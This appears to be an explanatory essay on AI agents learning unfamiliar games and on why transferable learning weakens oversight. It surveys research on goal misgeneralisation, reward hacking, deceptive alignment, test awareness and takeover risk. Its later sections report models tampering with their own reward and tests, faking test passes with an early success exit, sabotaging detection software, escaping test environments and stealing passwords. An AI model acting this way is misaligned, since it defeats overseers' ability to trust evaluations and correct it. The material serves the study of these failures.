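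In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. In TU93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened. Astra's developers had not supplied these tools for the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code or notepad.

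Astra also took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels when run in the adapter at maximum effort, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Leading models tend either to misunderstand a game and get stuck, or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it eventually won.

The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra beat successful players rather than everyone who tried. But the testers earned a bonus for each game they finished, not for saving actions, so some may have experimented more than they needed to. Astra could also reason through many possible moves before making one, and this reasoning didn't count as actions. The result therefore shows that Astra needs little experience of a new game, but not that it needs little computing.

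### New games, or a familiar kind of game?

Astra almost certainly hadn't memorised the semi-private games, but a developer could still train a model on similar ones, as may have happened with the older ARC puzzles. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep models trained this way out of its official scores, but an outside tester can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Claude Opus 5 scored about four times as high as the previous leader. The Decoder considered targeted training data and RL plausible causes of the jump, which it said Anthropic had not explained.

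If the leading models did practise on look-alike games, then like AdA, they would have learned quickly within a family of tasks that their training covered. That would still be an achievement, because the designers made the private games different from the public ones, and each has its own rules to discover. But it would be weaker evidence that the models can learn entirely different kinds of games.

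### What the test leaves out

Nothing on the screen moves in an ARC-AGI-3 game until the agent acts, so reaction speed and fine control don't matter. That suits large language models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much worse in Luo and colleagues' tests when the games didn't pause.

The games are also short. People who completed one typically took about eight minutes, whereas a commercial game can last dozens of hours and may require a player to remember something from many hours earlier. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are far less complex and open-ended than the real world, and says it doesn't regard Astra as AGI.

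Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to release its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require an agent to invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

Commercial games provide some evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, using only the screen image, and the card game Slay the Spire. Both games have been out for years, and there are many guides to them online. Slay the Spire 2 is a better test because it came out after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.6 Sol beat one of its randomised daily challenges, so it can't have been following a memorised solution. But the game is turn-based, and knowing the first one gives a player a head start. These results are single successes, without a fixed number of attempts or a human baseline, so they show that the model can win but not how reliably.

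### Can AI beat a new video game?

Researchers at New York University had argued that AI could not beat a new video game, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores supported that claim in March 2026. Models that could write software and solve hard mathematics problems could barely get through the introductory levels of simple puzzle games.

The argument no longer holds as a general claim, because unfamiliar rules alone don't stop the best agents. In the adapter, GPT-6 Astra learned 55 games whose rules and goals it had to discover. Failing the last level of one six-level game would have lowered its score by about half a percentage point, so its score of 99.9% means it completed essentially everything.

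The claim may still be true of commercial games that run in real time. SIMA 2's first attempts at tasks in ASKA came close to those of people new to the game, but each task covered only a short piece of it. No agent has yet been shown to finish a newly released action game with as little practice as a person needs. A convincing test would use games on the day they go on sale, including fast ones, and give the agent and first-time human players the same number of hours.

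## Why might transferable learning make agents harder to oversee?

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of 55 games without anyone explaining them. An agent with that ability is more useful than a program that plays only Go, but its developers find it harder to predict what it will do and to notice when it goes wrong. Many safety researchers expect this problem to grow as agents learn more kinds of task.

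They don't all argue for this in the same way. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a defence of their work at the AI company Mechanize, complain that their critics offer "no standard argument to respond to". The complaint is fair, but five claims come up again and again, and together they make a case about transfer in particular:

1. A game limits the situations a specialist can meet and the actions it can take, so testers can sample them.
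2. An agent built for new tasks will meet situations that nobody tested.
3. The agent's skill may carry over to a new task when its intended goal does not.
4. An agent that learns in use can change after its evaluation.
5. Broad competence includes an understanding of how people train and supervise the agent.

Comparing a Go program with an office agent illustrates each claim. The office agent is a language model that can use a company's email, files and payment system. Its developers trained it with RL on thousands of office tasks, such as answering customers and correcting spreadsheets, and rewarded it whenever its work passed an automatic check. A manager now gives it the unfamiliar task of clearing a backlog of 400 unpaid invoices, some of which lack the approval that company rules require.

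### What a tester can sample

If a Go program fails in a fraction p of its games, the chance that a tester sees no failure in n games is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%, so a tester who sees no failure in 3,000 games can be about 95% confident that the program fails in fewer than one game in 1,000. This assumes that later games come from the same source as the test games.

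KataGo shows how much depends on that assumption. Its adversary won by steering it into positions that rarely occur in normal play. Three thousand games against strong human players would probably not have revealed this weakness, so a tester can sample the situations in a game and still miss the ones where the agent fails.

The rules of Go did make that adversary easier to train, though, because they provided a complete list of legal moves and an exact definition of failure. A program could therefore search for the weakness automatically, and the worst possible result was a lost game. Nobody can write such a list for the office agent, and the automatic check would count some of its failures as successes, such as an invoice paid on a forged approval.

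Outside games, a specialist agent can do serious harm. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) discusses RL systems that might control power, traffic or farming. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake cuts off a hospital's electricity. Even a system that only adjusts one building's energy use could make so many small decisions that nobody could review them afterwards. The recommendation system behind a social media feed only chooses what to show next, but the paper cites Stuart Russell's view that such systems have pushed users towards more extreme content and so increased conflict online. Russell's larger claims about the political effects are hard to establish, but a narrow set of actions can clearly have wide consequences.

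A Go program is safe largely because its moves affect only the board, so the first claim is true of Go programs but much less true of specialized agents in general.

### The task that nobody tested

New situations are not always dangerous. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that AlphaGo faced positions against Lee Sedol that it had never seen in training, and still played at least as well as any human expert. Procgen agents handled unseen levels after training on enough other levels. If an office agent has trained on thousands of tasks, the invoices may be quite similar to what it saw in training.

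This is a good reason to expect the agent to be competent, but a weaker reason to rule out rare and serious failures. Suppose tests show that the office agent fails in fewer than 0.1% of familiar tasks, and that 5% of its work is of a kind nobody tested. If the failure rate on that work could be anything up to 100%, the tester can promise only that the overall rate is below

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

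The true rate may be close to 0.1%. But almost all of the 5.1% comes from what the tester doesn't know, and more tests on familiar tasks would hardly reduce it.

Some situations are hard to test at all. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls contexts in which an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". For the office agent, one such context might be the first day it can move large sums without approval. A tester can build an imitation payment system, but no money is at risk there, and a capable agent may be able to tell the difference. Carlsmith's plan begins by getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs. Its good behaviour then has to carry over to the dangerous ones, so the plan also relies on transfer.

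A company could instead have a person approve every payment. That would work for 400 invoices, but human approval is slow, so Whittlestone and colleagues expect economic pressure to let systems act without it. They also worry about agents that learn mainly in private simulations. If such training becomes good enough to transfer directly to the real world, the public may see fewer warning signs before a new system arrives.

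### Skill without the intended goal

A Go program plays badly when it reaches a position it can't handle. KataGo, for example, misjudged its ring of stones and lost. The third claim concerns a different failure, in which the agent remains skilful but uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

Suppose the office agent was rewarded in training for an empty to-do list, and the only way to empty the list was to do the work. An agent that learned to do the work properly would have earned the same reward as one that learned to empty the list. With the invoices, the two agents behave differently. The second can empty the list by marking unpaid invoices as paid or writing the missing approvals itself, and it is as skilled with the payment system as the first. Researchers have produced small versions of this failure in experiments, mostly in games.

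Reed and colleagues mentioned a simpler risk when they introduced Gato. Behaviour that is right in one setting, such as fighting in an arcade game, might transfer to a setting where it is wrong. They thought the safety of such transfer might require substantial new research.

Training is a search for weights that earn more reward. In a 2019 paper on what they called learned optimisation, Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered what could happen if that search produces a network that itself searches, by comparing possible actions and choosing the one that best serves some objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Because training acts on the network's behaviour, it can produce any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour on the training tasks.

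Meta-RL is a closer example of learned optimisation than AlphaGo, because its outer training loop produces an inner learning procedure that nobody wrote, while programmers wrote AlphaGo's tree search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied training makes learned optimisers more likely. In a simple task, a network can store a separate response for every situation, but across thousands of different tasks, one general procedure for working out what to do takes up less space.

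A network may have no objective, only habits that link situations to actions without representing any outcome. Researchers can't yet read most networks well enough to tell. Habits would be less worrying because they are likely to break down in a sufficiently strange situation, whereas a learned optimiser could find new routes to the wrong objective. But an office agent with a habit of emptying lists could still forge approvals without any plan.

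The more serious objection is that the office agent has read about fraud, audits and what managers mean by "clear the backlog". If asked whether it should forge an approval, it would say no. Older stories about machines that follow orders so literally that they cause disasters don't fit an agent that can interpret ordinary language so well. Pretraining has made one part of the problem easier, because developers no longer have to spell out every exception.

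But an agent can understand an instruction without that understanding controlling what it does. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, made this point in Toronto in November 2026, saying that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The RL stage after pretraining rewards whatever passes the check. If forged approvals sometimes pass, training makes forging more likely, no matter how well the model can explain fraud.

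Good behaviour might also generalise. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that, roughly, machine learning gives AIs alien motives and this leads to disaster. Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. For example, the office agent might have peculiar preferences about the wording of emails but do no harm as long as it follows the rules when it handles money. Developers would then need reliable behaviour in a limited set of situations, which is easier than giving an agent the whole of human morality.

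In an experiment by Owain Evans's team, described in BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*, a little narrow training led language models to praise dictators and give malicious advice. Evans calls this "emergent misalignment". It is worrying that so little training could do so much damage, but the result also suggests that a model's conduct in one area is tied to its conduct in others. If so, training in honesty might spread as well. The experiment shows only harmful behaviour spreading, so it doesn't settle whether good behaviour spreads as strongly.

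### An agent that changes after its test

A released Go program is usually a fixed set of weights, so every copy plays the same way. The developers can repeat their tests on any new version.

The office agent may have fixed weights too, but it keeps notes. Suppose it writes in its first week that the finance department takes three days to approve an invoice, but that the director's saved login works immediately. The next time it finds an invoice without approval, it may act differently from how it acted in its evaluation, when its notes were empty. AdA's behaviour changed between trials in the same way, though harmlessly.

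Whittlestone and colleagues warned in 2021 that RL systems might keep learning after release faster than people could follow, and found that existing proposals for governing AI had not dealt with this. They expected the first systems to be "frozen", meaning they would stop learning before release. But they thought most of the important uses would eventually require continued learning, because a frozen agent suits only a strictly controlled, unchanging environment. They also noted that methods for verifying safety were inadequate even for frozen systems.

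Written notes are much easier to supervise than changing weights. A manager can read them, delete the line about the director's login, or wipe the memory and return the agent to the state the developers tested. The fourth claim is therefore less alarming for language models that learn by writing notes than for the systems Whittlestone and colleagues had in mind.

Supervisors can still lose track of what an agent has learned, because an agent that handles 200 tasks a day completes about 18,000 between quarterly evaluations, and its notes may not be easy to read. Astra wrote some of its notes on ARC-AGI-3 in a compact notation of its own, and OpenAI's adapter preserved reasoning that even ARC Prize could not see. Wiping the agent's memory also erases what it has learned about the job, which is much of the reason for using an agent that learns.

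### Rewards that adapt to the user

Some researchers think learning after release would make agents safer. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that an agent that keeps learning, unlike a fixed system, could respond when the world changes, and could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and adjust.

They want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which come from measurable results in the world instead of an expert's opinion of an action. An agent with a single fixed measure could not serve many different users, so they propose a reward with two levels:

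- At the lower level, the agent maximises a number that a neural network calculates from signals in its environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results.
- At the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network, which changes the signals it uses and how much each one counts.

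For the office agent, the reward might at first be the number of invoices cleared. If suppliers complain and the manager is unhappy, the network learns to subtract something for each complaint. A little human feedback could therefore guide a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton say that people could often correct a bad reward step by step, as they do when they notice someone gaming a goal they have set. In the standard thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at any cost, signs of human concern would change the reward long before the AI had used up the Earth's resources.

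They admit that this gives no guarantee. They also accept that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They hope that the slowness of physical experiments will naturally limit how fast agents improve themselves, but this would do little to slow the office agent, whose work is entirely digital.

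The safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the plan leaves the main problem unsolved. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that agents which rely more heavily on RL will bring back failures that language models had seemed to avoid, because programmers write RL rewards in code rather than ordinary language. He adds that an agent may learn the wrong goal even from a good reward, and that open-ended learning creates severe problems of its own. He also doesn't expect using other AIs as supervisors to help much.

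User feedback may not be enough to correct an agent that can hide what it does. Suppose the manager rates honest work on the invoices at 6 out of 10, because it is slow. Forged approvals get 10 if the manager doesn't notice and 0 if the manager does. If the manager notices a fraction d of the time, forging gets an average rating of 10 × (1 − d), which is more than 6 whenever d is below 0.4. The feedback then trains the agent to forge approvals, although the manager would never have wanted that. As the agent gets better at hiding things, d falls. The corrections that Silver and Sutton count on therefore work well only for mistakes the manager can see.

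Developers usually deal with bad behaviour by watching the agent, adjusting its training and trying again. Byrnes expects this approach to eventually fail catastrophically for agents driven mainly by RL. He was less worried about the language models of 2025, because developers can easily give them feedback against lying and cheating, but that now looks too optimistic. Field recounts a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then invented a second user to persuade the person in charge that the code was acceptable. Ordinary fixes hadn't worked by then, though one case can't show that they never will.

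### An agent with information about its supervisors

A Go program receives the positions of the stones. Its input doesn't show whether a game is a test, and no move could affect its training or stop anyone from switching it off.

By contrast, the office agent's pretraining data probably included articles about how companies evaluate AI models, and its inbox may contain a message about next week's audit. Developers can't easily remove this kind of knowledge, because an agent plans better when it takes into account which tools it has, who can approve a payment and what the reviewers will check.

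The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in one of his Toronto lectures that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This weakens the evidence that tests provide. If an agent passes 100 tests, the same calculation as for the Go program gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3%. But if the agent recognises 90 of the tests and would behave well in those whatever its goals, only the other ten are informative, and the tester doesn't know which ten those are. Passing ten informative tests gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

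Michael Cohen and colleagues made a related argument in *Science* in 2024 about agents that plan over long periods. An agent that maximises its long-run reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing how it is rewarded, since either could leave it with less reward. Testing whether a capable agent would do this is dangerous if the test gives it a real chance to succeed. Testers can safely fake that chance, but the result proves little if the agent can detect the fake. Cohen and colleagues concluded that testing could not make such agents safe to release, and that the law should prevent developers from building them.

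The argument is strongest for agents that maximise reward over long periods, and it's uncertain how closely today's language models fit that description. Many train on tasks that last minutes or hours, and training shapes their behaviour without necessarily making reward their aim.

Knowing about supervision doesn't give an agent a motive to escape it. Most employees know about audits and don't commit fraud. An office agent with the right goal would use that knowledge to support supervision. If approvals were missing, it would recognise that the rule requiring them exists to prevent fraud, and ask the finance department about them. An agent that can't understand its supervisors' purposes would be worse at respecting them.

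The danger comes from combining this knowledge with a wrong goal. Suppose developers catch the agent forging approvals, penalise it, and see no more forgeries. They may have corrected the goal, or they may have trained the agent to forge only when nobody is watching. Hubinger and colleagues called an extreme form of the second possibility "deceptive alignment", in which a learned optimiser behaves well during training to keep its objective from being changed. A Go program that stops losing to an adversary may still have a hidden weakness, as KataGo's later versions did, but it has no information that distinguishes a test from a real game.

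### From weaker oversight to takeover

Whatever the office agent is trying to do, it may face untested tasks and change after release, so people can learn less from testing it before release than from testing the Go program. These problems alone don't show that the agent would resist control. To resist, it would need a wrong goal that survives training, something to gain from resisting, and enough ability to succeed.

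Some researchers think all of this is likely. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. They say that an AI far more capable than people would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that if someone built one with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome would be human extinction. They use Go to show how fast machines can pass people. In about a year, programs went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one to the strongest. This is good evidence that an AI's skill can grow quickly, but it isn't evidence about whether its goals would be wrong.

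Christiano gave the most prominent recent warning. He helped invent RL from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

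Days later, he put the risk for the next year at nearer 10% than 1%, and at significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). An even chance over three years works out at about 21% a year if the risk is the same each year, so his estimates are roughly consistent. They are his personal judgements, and he made clear that he was not speaking for OpenAI's board.

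RL is central to his reasoning. In a statement that 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026) translates into Chinese, he wrote that RL teaches models to get as much reward as they can. In theory, this could lead agents to undermine human control, gather resources and hide what they have done, in pursuit of goals that are linked to reward but differ from what people want. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is no longer only theoretical.

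His short timescale also depends on the claim that AI systems will soon speed up AI research so much that each generation quickly builds a better one. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year unless developers slow down. Someone who accepts everything he says about RL but expects slower progress could estimate a far lower risk for the next three years.

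Slower progress would also leave more time to find better methods of control. Developers can build better graders and fix rewards that agents exploit. Christiano thinks this will help for the next few generations of models, according to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

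## Do agents carry wrong goals and cheating into new tasks?

Researchers have tested parts of Christiano's argument about RL, first in small video games and later in language models. Their experiments cover three kinds of failure, and each bears on a different part of the argument about transfer. The corridor agent, trained with the treasure at the right-hand end, can illustrate all of them:

- **Competence.** Someone digs a pit in the corridor and the agent falls in. It was heading for the right place but couldn't get there safely. Failures like this support the claim that agents built for new tasks will meet situations nobody tested.
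- **Goal.** Someone moves the treasure to the left-hand end, and the agent walks briskly to the right. The reward was correct in training, but the agent learned a goal that merely coincided with it. This is goal misgeneralisation, and it supports the claim that skill can carry over to a new task when the intended goal does not.
- **Reward.** The designers forget to end the game at the treasure, so the agent steps on and off that square for ever and collects 1 each time. This is reward hacking. In a single game, it shows only that the reward was faulty. It matters for transfer if an agent that learned to cheat on some tasks goes on to cheat on others.

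The training reward helps to distinguish reward exploitation from goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly.

### A boat that never finished the race

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Most people assume that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent trained on the game's points. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in a large circle, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. The agent's boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way,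 yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

Suppose the course has 40 targets worth one point each, and the agent can circle the lagoon 20 times in the time a full race takes, hitting three targets per lap. Finishing the race earns 40 points, and circling earns 3 × 20 = 60. The learning worked in the sense that the agent found a policy that earns more of the reward it was given.

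Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a "shaping" reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to the real goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some fixed function Φ. If Φ measures progress along the course and γ is 1, the boat gains points by moving forward and loses the same number by going back, so a full circle earns nothing.

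The harm in CoastRunners stayed inside the game, and anyone watching the boat could see what had gone wrong. The case shows how a game limits the damage an agent can do, but it provides no evidence of transfer to new tasks, because the agent played only the game it had trained on.

OpenAI thought transfer might even help. An agent that had trained on many racing games could infer that finishing usually matters, and give that more weight than one game's odd scoring. But if driving off the road loses the agent only a few points in every training game, it might wrongly conclude that doing so matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

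### Perfect in training, dangerous on new levels

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) examines whether agents avoid a familiar danger in an unfamiliar place. The first test used a five-by-five grid with one goal square, worth +1, and one lava square, worth −1. The researchers counted running out of time, which earned 0, as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe.

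DQN agents learned their training grids perfectly but sometimes walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 different grids. The new grids came from the same generator and contained only things the agents had already seen.

Two changes made catastrophes much rarer. One was to train nine networks separately and average their Q values. In one new layout, an agent using a single network would have stepped left into the lava, but the average of all nine gave another move a higher value. The other change was to add a "blocker", a separate network trained on past accidents to predict whether an action would end in the lava. If the blocker predicted this with high confidence, the agent had to try its next-best action. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents with the blocker solved fewer new layouts than plain DQN, probably because the blocker was too cautious.

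The improvement did not carry over to a harder game. CoinRun is a platform game from the Procgen family in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained agents on 10 to 200 levels. Combining five agents did not significantly change how often they fell into the lava. In the grid, the fatal step comes immediately before the accident, whereas in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, unable to change course in mid-air.

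Kenton and colleagues then tried to predict accidents early enough to call a person. Each of the five agents estimates the return still to come, and the warning signal is

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the average of the five estimates, σ is their spread, and α and β set how much each counts. Estimates of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as 5, 5, 4, 1 and 0, but their spread is 0 instead of 2.1. The disagreement in the second set is a sign that the agents don't understand the situation. Including the spread improved predictions one step ahead for agents that had trained on ten levels. It helped less ten steps ahead, when a person would have more time to act, and less for agents that had trained on more levels.

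These were failures of competence. The agents were trying to reach the goal or the coin, and nothing suggests that they had learned to seek lava. The experiments are small, and 200 levels is very few by the standards of Procgen, where closing the gap between training and test performance took up to 10,000. Still, they show that a perfect training record is weak evidence that an agent will avoid rare disasters on new levels, even when those levels are of exactly the same kind.

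### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun to produce a different kind of failure. They kept the enemies and obstacles and trained agents on 100,000 levels, enough for the agents to become skilful. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test, they put the coin somewhere else in each level.

The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. As with the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and going right was evidently easier to learn. Training on a hundred thousand levels did not help, because the coin was in the same position in all of them.

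The agents' scores alone would not have revealed the problem. In a later experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a coin often lies on the way to the end. The trained agent's small advantage may have come just from being better at staying alive, but without the baseline its score would look like partial success.

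When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, training always put the cheese in the top right-hand corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent still used the location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

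They also produced a wrong goal that wasn't tied to a fixed position. In another maze game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. It behaved as if collecting keys were the goal, rather than a means of earning reward. The office agent that aims for an empty to-do list would be making the same kind of mistake.

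It isn't always clear which goal is the wrong one. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. If the designers meant "find lines", this was goal misgeneralisation, but a person with the same training might well have chosen the gem too.

### Did these agents have goals?

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent had no goal at all, only a habit of pressing "right". Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to make the question precise. Take the path τ that an agent followed in the new situation and calculate two probabilities:

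p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), with the sum over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), with the sum over possible devices d

A "device" is a fixed rule for reacting to what is immediately visible, and η is how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. If the path earns little reward and p_agent is larger than p_device, pursuit of some other reward explains the behaviour better than a device does, and the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation.

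They tried this in a grid world with paths they generated themselves. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced a path leading efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, so nobody could run it on a language model.

Another of their experiments gives the sceptic some support. Like DreamerV3, the CoinRun agents had both a policy and a critic. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood beside the wall at the end, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the policy reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different things, and neither was "get the coin". This is quite different from the learned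 optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues described, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they did not demonstrate one.

### Following a bad guide

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected further examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* and tightened the definition. Their definition also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which excludes failures caused by a lack of skill. It does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

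The most relevant case from DeepMind's researchers involves an adaptive agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, in an order that changed with every attempt. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and could observe both. In training, a second player often showed the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. The researchers then swapped in a player that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following this player despite the penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random.

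The agent had everything it needed to notice the mistake, but every guide in its training had been reliable, so the inner loop had never learned to check whether a guide was reliable. An agent that can adapt will not necessarily correct its own goal. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck. This was a failure of competence, and the agent lost less reward that way than by skilfully following the wrong guide.

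Another example is relevant to agents that keep learning after release. An agent was rewarded for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became good, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where a cleared forest could not regrow, it destroyed the forest permanently. Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralisation, though it could also be called slow learning, since the agent's own progress created a scarcity it had never experienced.

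A milder case occurred without any RL, in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. Its prompt contained ten examples of sums such as "j + o − 6", in which the model had to ask for the two unknown values before answering. When a sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked what 6 was.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, is harder to classify. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although its developers had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned "be informative" because its training contained few harmful questions, which would be a failure of goal. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice, which would be a failure of reward. Nobody can tell which it was without knowing what training rewarded.

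Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it wherever it was in the test. However, they warn that nobody can foresee every feature that ought to vary. For example, an assistant trained before the pandemic might learn to book restaurants rather than arrange meetings the way its user prefers, because nobody thought to include a pandemic in its training. They also say that they designed many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

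The two groups have good evidence that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation without keeping the intended goal. Their remedy was to train on a wider range of situations, which usually made agents pursue the intended goal more reliably. This complicates the argument that general agents are more dangerous.

### From flattery to tampering

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which learned a trick that worked in one lagoon, a language model might learn a strategy that carries over to new tasks, such as "do whatever makes the check pass". *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested for this. They trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could cheat, first by flattering a user's political views and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Then they gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it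 could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

The model edited its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A version without the training in cheating never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. The effect was real but very small, and the researchers had ordered the training tasks from minor to serious cheating. Training the model not to flatter users made tampering rarer but did not stop it.

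### When cheating in training changes other behaviour

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to ordinary practice. The researchers first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One cheat ends the test program early with the exit code for success, so tests that never ran appear to have passed. The researchers then trained the model with RL on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where they knew these cheats would work.

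At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, its behaviour got worse in tests unrelated to passing programming checks, although training had not rewarded this other misbehaviour. It went along with requests from malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals while giving reassuring answers. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of attempts.

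Three changes to training reduced the spread:

- **Preventing the cheating.** A model that never learned to cheat on the programming tasks did not develop the other problems.
- **More varied safety training.** Ordinary training on people's ratings of chat answers made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training on a wider range of situations did better.
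- **Permission to cheat.** In "inoculation prompting", the researchers told the model during RL that exploiting the checks was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

Inoculation prompting shows that the model carried over more than a habit of cheating. In the text a model learns from, people who secretly rig tests are often dishonest in other ways, so rewarding secret cheating may strengthen a dishonest character. If the model has permission to cheat, the same action is closer to following instructions. This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the link Evans's team found between narrow training and broad misconduct.

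Anthropic supplied the cheats in this experiment and selected tasks where they worked, so the result shows what can happen when prevention fails, not what usually happens in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misalignment until something in the context triggers it. The model that behaved well in chats but not as an agent is an example, and a tester who used only chats would have passed it.

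In a larger experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic trained a model of the same size class as its Opus models on 80 production tasks that it knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, this model broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training made no unauthorised attacks. However, the trained model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself. It appeared to have learned to pursue reward in whatever task it was doing, which is narrower than a general wish to do harm but harder to spot in routine tests.

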